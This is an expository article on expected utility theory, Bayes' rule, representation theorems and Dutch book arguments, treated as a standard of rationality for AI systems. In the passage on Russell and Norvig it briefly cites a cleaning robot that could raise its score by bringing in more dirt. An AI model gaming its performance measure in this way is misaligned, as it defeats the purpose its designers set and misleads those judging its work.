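# Decision theory and Bayesian reasoning as a standard of rationality for AI systems

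## The expected utility rule and what it is used for

Decision theory is the study of how agents choose among options, especially when they are unsure what each option will lead to. An agent is anything that chooses, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. Normative decision theory studies how an agent should choose, and its standard answer is expected utility theory. An agent that follows this theory assigns a probability to each way the world might be and updates those probabilities by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in. The agent then chooses the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the act's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

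The mathematics of probability dates from the seventeenth century. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the best-known formulation of the expected utility rule in 1944, and in 1954 Leonard Savage extended it to agents who must supply their own probabilities. Economists, doctors and philosophers use the rule. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) adopted it as their account of what a rational machine would do, and it remains a common standard for judging the choices of AI systems. Whether it is a good standard depends partly on the arguments for the rule, and partly on whether a real machine can follow it and where the machine gets its probabilities and values.

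### The parts of a decision

Acts are the things an agent can do. States are the ways the world might be that lie outside the agent's control but affect the result; exactly one of them is the actual one. An outcome is what follows when the agent performs a certain act in a certain state. The agent gives each state s a probability p(s), and gives the outcome of act a in state s a utility u(a, s), a number for how strongly the agent prefers it. The expected utility of the act is then

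EU(a) = Σ p(s) · u(a, s),

where the sum runs over all the states. Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, takes the case of someone who wonders whether to spend a year living on a boat that has a 50% chance of being seaworthy. If the year aboard has a utility of 200 on a sound boat and 20 on an unsound one, its expected utility is 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110. Staying at home has a utility of 100 either way, so the rule favours the boat.

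The probabilities are usually the agent's own degrees of belief, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* notes that the formula works equally well with objective chances, or with the degrees of belief that the evidence warrants. Most decision theorists now treat utility as a measure of preference, which need not be pleasure or self-interest. Someone who would rather give to charity than dine out has a higher utility for giving. Utility also differs from money. Daniel Bernoulli observed in 1738 that a rich man may sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for a ticket with an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing, while a pauper may not, although the sums are the same for both.

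One can measure an agent's utilities by offering it lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* uses the example of a traveller who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Give Amsterdam a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1. If the traveller is indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has a utility of 3/4. A scale from 1 to 5 would give Bangkok a utility of 4 and describe the same preferences equally well. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, so only ratios of differences are meaningful. We therefore cannot tell from two people's utilities which of them would gain more from a trip to Cardiff. Axioms about preference are meant to explain why an agent's preferences should fit such a scale.

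### A medical example

Suppose 1% of the patients who come to a clinic with a certain complaint have a serious disease. A test for it is positive in 90% of those who have the disease and 9% of those who don't, so a positive result is ten times as likely in a patient who has it. How likely is a patient who tests positive to have the disease?

Bayes' rule gives the answer. For a hypothesis h and a piece of evidence e,

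p(h | e) = p(e | h) · p(h) / p(e),

where p(h | e) means the probability of h given e. The probability before the evidence, here 1%, is the prior, and the probability after it is the posterior. Updating in this way is also called conditioning. Of 10,000 such patients, 100 are ill and 90 of those test positive; 9,900 are healthy and 891 of those test positive. The ill therefore make up 90 of 981 positives, which is 10/109, or about 9%. The test has raised the probability ninefold, and the patient is still very probably healthy.

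Whether to treat depends on the utilities as well. Let them be as follows.

| | Ill | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Treat | 80 | 90 |
| Do not treat | 0 | 100 |

If p is the probability of disease, treatment has an expected utility of 80p + 90(1 − p), and no treatment has 100(1 − p). Treatment is better when 80p exceeds 10(1 − p), which happens when p is above 1/9, or about 11%. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) give the general form of this threshold in *The threshold model revisited*, and it goes back to the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer. The threshold is 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating an ill patient (here 80) and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one (here 10). B and H are differences between utilities, and the threshold depends only on their ratio, so doubling every number in the table or adding 50 to each would not change it.

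After one positive test, the probability of disease is 9%, just below the threshold for treatment. If a second test is also positive, and its errors are independent of the first test's, the odds of disease rise tenfold, from 10:99 to 100:99. The probability is then about 50%, and treatment is clearly right.

| Evidence | Probability of disease | EU of treating | EU of not treating |
|---|---|---|---|
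| No test | 1% | 89.9 | 99.0 |
| One positive test | 9.2% | 89.1 | 90.8 |
| Two positive tests | 50.3% | 85.0 | 49.7 |

This calculation assumes that the tests are independent. If some harmless condition sets off both tests, the second result adds little, and a doctor who multiplied by ten again would be overconfident. The action the rule recommends may also differ from the one that suits the most likely state. At a 15% probability of disease, the doctor should treat the patient, who is probably healthy, because missing the disease is eight times as bad as treating it needlessly.

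The same arithmetic shows when to gather more evidence. After one positive result, a doctor who decides at once has an expected utility of at most 90.8. A doctor who orders the second test, and treats only if it is positive, has an expected utility of 96.6, so the test is worth having unless its cost and risk exceed 5.8 points on the same scale. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, turned this into a rule with two cut-offs. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower one, treats without further testing above the upper one, and tests in between.

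### Causal and evidential readings

The doctor's decision to treat is no evidence about whether the patient is ill, but some choices are evidence about the state of the world. For those choices, decision theorists disagree about what "the probability of an outcome given an act" means. The standard case is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick discussed in 1969. An agent may take a closed box alone, or take it together with an open box that holds $1,000. A predictor who is right 90% of the time has already put $1 million in the closed box if she expected the agent to take it alone, and nothing if she expected the agent to take both. Taking one box is strong evidence that the million is there, and evidential decision theory takes this into account by using the ordinary conditional probability. With dollars standing in for utility, one box is worth 0.9 × 1,000,000 = 900,000, and two boxes are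 worth 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000. Causal decision theory counts only what the act can bring about. The box is already full or empty, so the agent must use the same probability of a full box for both acts, and taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever that probability is. The formula above is the causal version, because p(s) does not vary with the act. The evidential version replaces p(s) with p(s | a). If the act and the state together determine the outcome, the two versions give the same answer whenever the choice is no evidence about the state.

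### Normative, descriptive and prescriptive theories

People do not always choose as the rule directs, and how much that matters depends on what kind of theory the rule is meant to be. Bell, Raiffa and Tversky (1988), in *Descriptive, Normative, and Prescriptive Interactions in Decision Making*, distinguish three kinds by how each is judged. A descriptive theory is about how people actually choose, and is judged by how well it fits their behaviour. A normative theory is about how an ideally rational agent would choose, and is judged by whether it is an acceptable idealisation. A prescriptive theory advises real people with limited time and attention, and is judged by whether it improves their decisions.

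They illustrate the difference with an experiment by Barbara McNeil and colleagues, who asked patients, graduate students and physicians to imagine having lung cancer and to choose between two treatments. One carried a 10% risk of death during treatment but offered better odds of being alive after five years. When the experimenters gave the figures as death rates, 61% chose the treatment with no immediate risk; when they gave the same figures as survival rates, 37% did. This result does not count against a normative theory on which wording is irrelevant, but a descriptive theory has to explain it. It is also a practical problem for someone advising patients, and showing both sets of figures together only partly solves it. Bell and colleagues report that people who saw both still chose much as if they had seen the death rates alone.

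*The point of normative models in judgment and decision making* (Baron, 2012) assigns the three kinds of theory to philosophy, psychology and engineering, and argues for keeping them apart. If researchers assumed that people are rational and inferred the norm from what they do, they would find no errors to correct. That seems right, but a gap between norm and behaviour does not by itself show that the behaviour is at fault. For example, doctors often treat at probabilities well away from the Pauker–Kassirer threshold, and Djulbegovic and colleagues trace part of the discrepancy to misuse of the model. In some conditions, such as recurrent blood clots, the event that treatment should prevent also defines the disease, and an analyst who enters it as both a probability and a utility mistakenly counts it twice.

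An AI system can reasonably use the expected utility rule even if people don't follow it. In their textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents*, David Poole and Alan Mackworth accept that prospect theory, which describes how people choose, predicts human decisions better than expected utility does. They still base their artificial agents on expected utility, because a theory that fits human choices well is not necessarily the best design for a machine. They add that a machine that deals with people should take account of how people reason.

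### A standard, a procedure and a prediction

Someone who accepts the expected utility rule as normative can still use it in different ways. They can use it as a standard for judging choices, either after the fact or from outside. An agent can follow it as a procedure, listing states and multiplying probabilities by utilities. An observer can also use it to predict what an agent will do.

As a standard, the rule applies only to the choice, not to the reasoning behind it. Thoma notes that an action can be rational in this sense even if the agent calculated nothing. Whether a choice is rational also doesn't depend on luck. A doctor who withholds treatment after one positive test will turn out to be wrong about 9 patients in every 100, but each choice is still correct given the evidence available at the time.

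Using the rule as a procedure can be self-defeating, because calculation takes time, and Baron points out that the resulting loss may exceed whatever the agent gains over a simple rule of thumb. The rule might therefore be an excellent standard for judging decisions even if it is a poor way to make them, at least for some agents in some situations. It also requires probabilities and utilities, and Bell and colleagues do not believe that people carry a full set of these in their heads for an analyst to uncover. In their account of decision analysis, the client constructs the numbers gradually, starting with a few simple hypothetical comparisons, then finding inconsistencies and revising them.

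Economists use the rule mainly to predict behaviour, such as the demand for insurance. An observer can also use it to infer an agent's beliefs and desires from its choices, as Frank Ramsey proposed in the 1920s, but only to the extent that those choices fit the rule. Even a good fit shows only that the agent, whether a person or a program, behaves as if it maximised expected utility. It may do so without representing probabilities or utilities internally.

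### How the rule entered AI

Von Neumann helped to found decision theory and to develop the computer. Some of the first programs for medical diagnosis, in the 1960s, used Bayes' rule directly. Henrion, Breese and Horvitz (1991) explain in *Decision Analysis and Expert Systems* that this was difficult because a patient may have any combination of diseases and show any combination of findings. With ten of each, a complete model needs over a million separate probabilities. Programmers reduced the number to 109 by assuming that each patient has only one disease and that, given the disease, the findings are independent of one another. These assumptions are crude, but a system that F. T. de Dombal and colleagues built using them diagnosed acute abdominal pain correctly in over 90% of cases, while expert physicians averaged 65% to 80%.

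Enthusiasm nevertheless faded in the early 1970s. Many of the programs were awkward to use, critics mocked the assumptions as "Idiot's Bayes", and researchers had found an alternative in systems of if-then rules. The best known was MYCIN, for bacterial infections, which attached a "certainty factor" between −1 and 1 to each rule and required no priors. Henrion and colleagues argue that MYCIN in effect treated all infections as equally common beforehand. In the clinic example, a doctor who began from even odds instead of 1% would put the probability of disease after one positive test at 10/11, or 91%, and would treat at once.

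Interest had revived by the time Horvitz, Breese and Henrion published *Decision Theory in Expert Systems and Artificial Intelligence* (1988), largely because there were better ways to represent the problem. A belief network is a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity and each arrow is a direct dependence. Its builder needs to supply only the probabilities of each node given the nodes that point to it. An influence diagram adds nodes for decisions and utility. These diagrams let builders drop the crude assumptions without having to find a million numbers, and they led to systems such as Pathfinder, for lymph node diseases. *Rationality and its Roles in Reasoning* (Doyle, 1992) suggested that the economic theory of rationality might come to matter as much as logic for mechanising reasoning.

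Textbook writers then made the expected utility rule part of the definition of AI. *Intelligent Agents* (Russell and Norvig, 1995) defines an ideal rational agent as one that always takes the action it can expect to maximise its performance measure, given everything it has perceived and whatever knowledge its designers built in. The performance measure plays the role of utility, but people outside the agent choose it, and they can choose badly. For example, a cleaning robot that scores points for the dirt it collects could raise its score by bringing in more dirt.

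In the section *What Is AI?* of a later edition of the same textbook, Russell and Norvig use the name "standard model" for giving a machine an objective and building it to achieve the best expected result. They note that economics, statistics and control theory use the same model. They also give two reservations. The first is that perfectly rational choice in a complex environment takes more computation than any machine has. The second is that designers struggle to state the objective completely outside artificial tasks such as chess. For example, a self-driving car whose only goal was safety would never leave the garage.

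## How axioms about preference lead to probabilities and utilities

The doctor in the clinic example assigned a utility to each outcome and weighted it by the outcome's probability. Decision theorists defend both the numbers and the averaging with representation theorems. A representation theorem is a proof that if an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms, one can describe the agent as maximising some quantity. Some of these theorems also prove the converse.

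The simplest theorem of this kind concerns a finite list of options and no uncertainty. Every option can be given a number, with higher numbers for preferred options, if and only if the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Completeness means that, for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that if the agent ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then it ranks A at least as high as C.

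These numbers record only an order, so averaging them makes no sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Decision Theory* gives an example in which one pair of options has the numbers 2 and 4 and another pair has 0 and 5. The first pair has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. Raising the 5 to 10 leaves the order of the four options unchanged but gives the second pair the higher average. To get numbers we can average, we need to know how the agent ranks gambles.

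### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern considered preferences over lotteries. A lottery yields each of several outcomes with a known probability, and an outcome may itself be a lottery. The notation pA + (1 − p)C means the lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. The agent must have preferences over every lottery, including those with several stages, and must treat a multi-stage lottery as equal to a single-stage lottery with the same overall probabilities.

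The first two axioms are completeness and transitivity, now applied to all lotteries. The other two are as follows.

- Continuity: if the agent ranks A at least as high as B, and B as C, then for some probability p it is indifferent between B and pA + (1 − p)C.
- Independence: for any C and any p above 0, the agent ranks A at least as high as B exactly when it ranks pA + (1 − p)C at least as high as pB + (1 − p)C.

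Continuity implies that no outcome is infinitely worse than another. Many people think they would never accept a chance of death in return for $10, but, as the same encyclopedia entry notes, they would cross a street, at some risk of death, to pick up a $10 bill. Independence means that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, does not change which of them the agent prefers. *The normative decision theory in economics* (Małecka 2019) reports that von Neumann and Morgenstern's formulation did not include this axiom, and that Paul Samuelson, Jacob Marschak and John Nash each proposed it separately by 1950.

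The theorem is that an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy these four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u on the outcomes such that the agent ranks lotteries by their expected utility.

### Building the utility function

We can find u with lotteries, as in the example of the traveller choosing between Cardiff, Bangkok and Amsterdam. In the clinic example, the patient's best outcome is to be healthy and untreated (utility 1), and the worst is to be ill and untreated (utility 0). Suppose the patient is indifferent between being healthy but treated and a lottery with a 90% chance of the best outcome and a 10% chance of the worst. Suppose also that the patient is indifferent between being ill and treated and a lottery with an 80% chance of the best outcome and a 20% chance of the worst. These two outcomes then have utilities of 0.9 and 0.8, which are the numbers in the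 doctor's table divided by 100.

After one positive test, the probability of disease is 9.2%. Treatment is then a lottery with a 9.2% chance of being ill and treated and a 90.8% chance of being healthy but treated. If we replace each outcome with the best-or-worst lottery that the patient ranks equal to it, treatment gives a 0.092 × 0.8 + 0.908 × 0.9 = 0.891 chance of the best outcome, and otherwise the worst. Withholding treatment gives a 0.908 chance of the best outcome, and otherwise the worst, so the patient should prefer not to be treated. These two chances are the acts' expected utilities, because on this scale an act's expected utility is the chance of the best outcome in a best-or-worst lottery that the agent ranks equal to the act.

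This argument uses every axiom. Continuity guarantees that every middle outcome has a matching lottery. Independence allows the agent to swap the outcome for its match inside a larger lottery, since everything else stays the same. Independence also explains why a greater chance of the best outcome is better. A lottery with a 90.8% chance of the best outcome and one with an 89.1% chance share an 89.1% chance of the best outcome and a 9.2% chance of the worst. They differ only in the remaining 1.7%, where the first gives the best outcome and the second gives the worst. Completeness guarantees that the agent has a ranking at each step, and transitivity combines the steps into a ranking of the original acts. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) gives a computer-checked proof that relies on the same facts about mixtures.

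Conversely, an agent that ranks lotteries by expected utility satisfies independence. Mixing A and B with C multiplies the utility of each by p and adds the same amount, (1 − p)u(C), to both, so their order can't change.

As on the traveller's scale, only the zero point and the unit are arbitrary, because once two outcomes have numbers, the patient's indifferences fix the rest. Squaring the utilities, for example, would keep the four outcomes in order but lower 0.9 to 0.81. The matching lottery would still have an expected utility of 0.9, so the utilities would no longer reflect the patient's indifference between that outcome and the lottery.

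### Savage's theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem assumes that the agent already has probabilities. A mountaineer deciding whether to attempt a summit may have weather statistics, but must still judge how well they apply to that day. Savage's theorem derives both probabilities and utilities from preferences. Frank Ramsey had proposed a similar result nearly three decades earlier, without a full proof.

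Savage's agent ranks acts, each of which assigns an outcome to every state. An event is a set of states. Suppose the agent wants a certain prize. If she prefers an act that wins her the prize if E happens to one that wins it if F happens, then by Savage's definition she considers E more likely than F.

Letting her bet on coin tosses too can turn such comparisons into numbers. Ten tosses have 1,024 possible sequences. Suppose she is indifferent about which one to bet on. If she would rather bet that a patient is ill than bet on 93 of the sequences, but would rather bet on 94 of them than on the illness, her probability of illness is between 93/1,024 and 94/1,024, or between about 9.1% and 9.2%. More tosses would narrow the range.

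The best known of Savage's six axioms is the sure-thing principle. It concerns four acts of the following form.

| Act | Outcome if E happens | Outcome if E does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| f | X | Z |
| g | Y | Z |
| f′ | X | W |
| g′ | Y | W |

An agent who ranks f at least as high as g must also rank f′ at least as high as g′, because f and g differ only if E happens, and in that case they differ exactly as f′ and g′ do. For example, suppose an investor will hold cash if the government loses an election, and would rather hold shares than gold if it wins. She should still prefer shares to gold if she plans to hold bonds instead of cash after a defeat. The principle plays the same role for events as independence does for lotteries, and critics dispute both.

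Savage also requires that preferences be complete and transitive, that the agent rank outcomes the same way in every state, that the size of a prize not affect which event she would rather bet on, and that she prefer at least one act to another. The last axiom is that one can divide the states into parts so small that changing an act's outcome in any one of them would not reverse a strict preference. This is plausible because one can divide the states by the results of repeated coin tosses. Savage proved that exactly one probability function fits the agent's comparisons of events. Each act then amounts to a lottery over outcomes, and the utilities follow from the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem.

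This result depends on strong assumptions about which acts the agent can compare. Savage requires an act for every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including one that brings total bliss to everyone even if a meteor wipes out humanity. Describing outcomes carefully makes the problem worse. If lemonade is better in hot weather, the outcome should be "drinking lemonade in hot weather", so that its value does not vary with the state. The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Decision Theory* notes that there must then be an act that yields this outcome when the weather is cold.

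The uniqueness of the probabilities also depends on assuming that an outcome is worth the same in every state. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, list this dependence among the objections to arguments of this kind. Suppose an agent's bets fit a 2/3 probability of rain. The same bets fit a probability of 1/2 equally well if the prize is worth twice as much to her when it rains, because her choices depend only on the product of probability and utility.

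Richard Jeffrey's theory, for which the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the representation theorem, does not require the impossible acts. Its agent has preferences over propositions, including propositions about what she will do, and needs to rank only those she thinks possible. However, her preferences do not uniquely determine her probabilities. Two probability functions can fit the same preferences and differ even on which of two propositions is more likely. James Joyce restored uniqueness by adding axioms about which propositions the agent finds more likely, but this assumes some facts about belief instead of deriving them from preferences.

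### Cox's theorem

The physicist Richard Cox argued in 1946 that one can derive the laws of probability without mentioning choice. Cox assumed that a reasoner gives each proposition a plausibility, which is a single real number. He also assumed that the plausibility of "not A" depends only on that of A, and that the plausibility of "A and B" depends only on that of A and that of B given A. The reasoner must also get the same answer by every valid route, for example whether it works out "A and B and C" by first combining A with B or B with C. Given some smoothness conditions, Cox concluded that one can always rescale such plausibilities to obey the laws of probability. Bayes' rule follows, because one may take A and B in either order. The main objection is that someone with very little evidence may have no exact number for a proposition, and may be unable to say which of two propositions is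 more plausible. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern also showed in 1999 that Cox's conclusion can fail when there are only finitely many propositions, unless one assumes that the possible plausibilities lie close enough together.

### Afriat's theorem and observed choices

It is hard to check whether a real agent satisfies Savage's axioms, because they cover every conceivable comparison. Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that some of them, such as continuity conditions, have no testable content for a finite set of options. Economists who study revealed preference, meaning preference as shown by actual choices, have therefore looked for conditions they can check on a finite record of choices. The best-known result, published by Sydney Afriat in 1967, concerns purchases at known prices.

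Suppose a shopper makes these two purchases.

| | Apples, each | Bread, per loaf | Basket bought | Its cost | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | $2 | $1 | 4 apples, 1 loaf | $9 | $6 |
| Week 2 | $1 | $2 | 1 apple, 4 loaves | $9 | $6 |

In week 1 she could have bought the second basket and had $3 left for more food. If more food is always better, she must strictly prefer the first basket. In week 2 she could have bought the first basket and had $3 left, so she must strictly prefer the second. No utility function that rises with the amount of food can fit both choices.

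The generalised axiom of revealed preference excludes such patterns. A purchase reveals that the shopper ranks the basket she bought at least as high as any basket that cost no more at the time. If a chain of these rankings places basket A at least as high as basket B, then A must not have been cheaper than B when she bought B. Afriat's theorem is that a finite set of purchases satisfies this axiom if and only if there is a continuous, concave utility function, increasing in the quantity of each good, under which every purchase was the best the shopper could afford.

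The test is a set of linear inequalities. For each purchase t, with basket xₜ and prices pₜ, one looks for a utility level uₜ and a positive number λₜ, the value of an extra dollar, such that

uₛ − uₜ ≤ λₜ · (cost of xₛ at prices pₜ − cost of xₜ at prices pₜ)

for every pair of purchases s and t. For our shopper, this requires u₂ − u₁ ≤ −3λ₁ and u₁ − u₂ ≤ −3λ₂. Adding the two gives 0 ≤ −3(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible. Afriat also proposed a measure of how serious a violation is, based on how far one must shrink the budgets before the contradiction disappears. Here they must shrink by a third, to the point where the other basket is no longer cheaper than the budget.

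Afriat's theorem covers utility but not probability. Federico Echenique and Kota Saito (2015) found a corresponding condition for people who divide money among assets that pay out in different states of the world. It holds exactly when one set of probabilities and one concave utility function fit all the choices. Usually many utility functions fit a finite record, and these tests don't restrict what the agent wants. Andrews, who proposes using the tests to evaluate and train language models, warns that a model could pass and still have terrible beliefs and aims.

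### From a description to a requirement

*Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* says that representation theorems provide the most compelling arguments for maximising expected utility. But the theorems show only that an agent who obeys the axioms can be described as maximising expected utility under some set of probabilities and utilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, following Lyle Zynda, sets out the two further premises the argument needs: that rational preferences obey the axioms, and that an agent who fits this description really has those probabilities and utilities and really prefers acts with higher expected utility.

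The first premise needs support from outside the mathematics. Małecka argues that the axioms at most define "rational", and that it doesn't follow that anyone ought to obey them. In her survey *Decision Theory*, Lara Buchak (2016) compares the axioms to the rules of logic. Logic tests whether beliefs are consistent, whatever they are about, and the axioms are meant to do the same for preferences. This comparison is a good defence of an axiom only if breaking the axiom is a kind of inconsistency, which critics of completeness and independence deny. The comparison doesn't apply to Savage's requirement that states be finely divisible, which is included to make the proof work.

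Meacham and Weisberg object to the second premise. They point out that describing a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic does not make it one. They also imagine that a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. Holmes now wants to put Irene Adler in danger, yet he still acts to keep her safe. Because his preferences have not changed, the theorem assigns him the same probabilities and utilities as before, which no longer match his beliefs and desires.

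Even without such strange cases, other descriptions may fit the same preferences. Suppose an agent's degree of belief in each state is the square of the probability that Savage's theorem assigns, and the agent takes the square root of that degree of belief before weighing outcomes. For a fair coin, this agent believes in heads and tails to degree 1/4 each, which violates the laws of probability, but it still makes exactly the same choices as an expected utility maximiser.

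Constructivists reply that probabilities and utilities are only a convenient way to describe preferences, and that an agent whose preferences violate the axioms has no probabilities or utilities. On this view, "maximise expected utility" means "have preferences that obey the axioms", and it doesn't matter what the agent computes. Meacham and Weisberg object that this makes the theorem pointless, because the claim that an agent should choose as if it maximised expected utility just repeats the assumption that it should obey the axioms.

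The theorem adds no new reason to obey the axioms, but it shows how much they require, which is not obvious from reading them. For example, someone whose preferences satisfy all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms cannot rank every money lottery by its average payout minus a penalty for variance.

Realists hold that degrees of belief and strengths of desire exist whether or not the agent's preferences are coherent. On this view the expected utility rule gives substantive advice, but realists need a separate argument for it. Thoma describes Richard Pettigrew's argument that if utility includes everything the agent cares about, she should be guided by her best estimate of how much utility each act will bring. A result of Bruno de Finetti's suggests that this estimate should be the expected value, because for any other weighted sum there is an expected value that comes closer to the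 truth whatever happens. Someone who also cares how widely the results may vary could reject the argument's assumption that a single estimate should settle the choice.

The two views differ over what the rule requires of an agent. In another of Meacham and Weisberg's examples, drinking a glass of good whisky has the highest expected utility for Jones, but Jones pours it down the sink. Jones still obeys the axioms, because an expected utility maximiser who disapproved of drink could have the same preferences. Buchak distinguishes between requiring agents to maximise the expectation of the utility function they actually have and requiring only that there be some utility function whose expectation they maximise. Jones violates the first requirement but meets the second, and only the second is equivalent to obeying the axioms.

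Functionalism, an intermediate position, holds that utilities are real psychological states but partly consist in their role in preference. A functionalist can interpret an agent's choices as a whole and treat a few of them as mistakes. In Buchak's example, a person generally takes an umbrella when the chance of rain is at least 50%, but once leaves it at home when rain is almost certain. We would still say that she finds carrying an umbrella only a moderate burden. An agent can therefore have a utility function and sometimes fail to maximise expected utility, but its choices must fit the function well enough for the interpretation to be worth making.

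## Sure-loss arguments for consistent beliefs and rankings

The representation theorems do not explain why an agent should obey the axioms. A common argument for obeying them is that an agent who breaks them will accept a set of deals that is certain to leave it worse off. This is called the Dutch book argument when the deals are bets and the money-pump argument when they are trades. Frank Ramsey mentioned the Dutch book argument in passing in the 1920s, and Bruno de Finetti developed it in the 1930s.

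### The Dutch book argument

Suppose an agent assigns a probability of 0.6 to rain tomorrow and 0.5 to no rain. By her own probabilities, a fair price is 60 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it rains and 50 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it stays dry. A bookmaker sells her both for $1.10. Exactly one bet pays, so she gets back $1 and loses 10 cents whatever the weather. If her probabilities were 0.4 and 0.5, the bookmaker would buy the same two bets from her for 90 cents, and she would have to pay out $1, again losing 10 cents.

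A Dutch book is a set of bets, each fair by the agent's own probabilities, that together lose money whatever happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* shows how to make one against anyone who breaks a basic law of probability. The laws are that no probability is negative, that a certainty has probability 1, and that the probability that one or the other of two incompatible events happens is the sum of their probabilities. Someone breaks the addition law if, for example, she gives each of two horses a 0.3 chance of winning a race but gives only a 0.5 chance that one or the other will win. A bookmaker can sell her a $1 bet on each horse for a total of 60 cents, and buy from her a $1 bet that either will win for 50 cents. If either horse wins, she collects $1 on that horse and owes $1 on the combined bet, so she loses 10 cents whatever the result.

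### De Finetti's theorem and its converse

De Finetti proved that if an agent states probabilities for a finite list of events and no probability function agrees with all of them, there is a Dutch book against her. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse in 1955, that there is no Dutch book against an agent whose probabilities obey the laws of probability.

The converse also holds. If an agent's probabilities obey the laws of probability, each fair bet has an expected value of zero by those probabilities. So does any finite collection of fair bets, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. A collection that lost money in every case would have a negative expected value, so no such collection exists. Without this result, the Dutch book argument would give no reason to obey the laws, because coherent agents might be open to sure losses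 too.

The theorem also provides a measure of incoherence. Andrews suggests using the largest profit a bookmaker can guarantee per dollar of total stakes, which a computer can find by solving a set of linear inequalities. For the agent with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, this profit is 5 cents.

A bookmaker who took the other side of every bet would give an incoherent agent a sure gain. The philosopher Alan Hájek calls this a "Czech book", and it seems to be as good a reason to be incoherent as the Dutch book is to be coherent. Hájek answers by considering agents who accept bets that are better than fair as well as fair ones. Only incoherent agents are then open to a sure loss, while coherent agents can have sure gains too. For instance, a coherent agent with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 would pay 45 cents for each of the two weather bets.

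### A Dutch book over time

These bets test an agent's probabilities at a single moment, so they do not show that she should update by conditioning. David Lewis extended the argument to updating with a further set of bets, some of which the bookmaker offers only after the evidence arrives.

Suppose a geologist thinks that a survey has a 50% chance of finding a certain rock formation, and that there is an 80% chance of oil if it does. If the survey finds the formation, conditioning would set her probability of oil at 80%, but she plans to set it at only 60%, to be cautious. A bookmaker who knows her plan sells her three bets before the survey. If the survey finds the formation, he buys one from her at a price set by her new probability. The table shows what she gains or loses on each bet, in cents.

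| Bet | Formation and oil | Formation, no oil | No formation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys for 40¢: pays $1 if there is a formation and oil | +60 | −40 | −40 |
| Buys for 40¢: pays 80¢ if there is no formation | −40 | −40 | +40 |
| Buys for 10¢: pays 20¢ if there is a formation | +10 | +10 | −10 |
| Sells for 60¢ after the survey: pays $1 if there is oil | −40 | +60 | no bet |
| Total | −10 | −10 | −10 |

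Every price is fair by the geologist's probabilities at the time. Together, the two 40-cent bets are equivalent to an 80-cent bet on oil that is refunded if there is no formation. If there is a formation, she sells that bet back for 60 cents and loses 20. The 10-cent bet evens out this loss, so that she loses the same amount with or without a formation. In general, she loses the gap between the conditional probability and the planned one, multiplied by the probability of the evidence. Here that is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10 cents. If she planned to go above 80%, the bookmaker would reverse the bets. Brian Skyrms proved the converse, that an agent who plans to condition avoids such losses.

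The flaw in the geologist's plan is easier to see if we compare her current probability of oil with the average of the probabilities she plans to have after the survey. Suppose she gives oil a 20% chance if there is no formation, and plans to stay at 20% in that case. Her current probability is 50%, but the average is 40%. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) uses a gap of this kind to define incoherence in machine-learning models, few of which update by exact conditioning. If D is the distance between a model's current forecast and its average forecast after updating, the largest share of the model's wealth that a bookmaker can be sure of taking is D/(1 + D), under betting rules that limit what the model can owe. For a yes-or-no event, a gap of 25 percentage points could cost the model a fifth of its wealth.

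### Why arguments about updating are weaker

Many philosophers who accept the Dutch book argument for the laws of probability doubt the version for updating. One reason is that the bookmaker needs to know the geologist's plan before the survey. If she has no plan and settles on 60% when she sees the formation, he can't tell beforehand whether to sell her the three bets or buy them. Bas van Fraassen concluded that the argument counts only against planning to depart from conditioning, because someone who departs from it without planning to is not open to a sure loss.

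The argument also assumes that the things the agent might learn exclude one another. Suppose someone draws one of three numbered balls, and the agent will be told either that it is ball 1 or 2, or that it is ball 2 or 3. Her probability for ball 2 is now 1/3, and if she conditions on what she is told, it will rise to 1/2 in both cases. A bookmaker can buy a $1 bet on ball 2 from her for 33 cents and later sell it back to her for 50 cents. She could avoid this loss by conditioning on which message she received, since she will receive only one. Gallow, who considers Dutch book arguments for conditioning invalid, suggests that the things an agent might learn may not always exclude one another.

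The most influential objection is that the same method supports a principle that seems false. This principle, Reflection, requires that, supposing you will later give a claim probability r, you give it probability r now. Van Fraassen constructed a Dutch book over time against anyone who violates it. But David Christensen imagines someone who has just taken a drug that will make him believe, an hour from now, that he can fly. He should not take that future belief as a sign that he will be able to. Ordinary forgetting also produces counterexamples. William Talbott describes a woman who had spaghetti last night and eats it about one night in ten. She is right to be nearly certain now that she ate it, even though in a year she will have forgotten and will put the probability that she ate it on that date at about 0.1.

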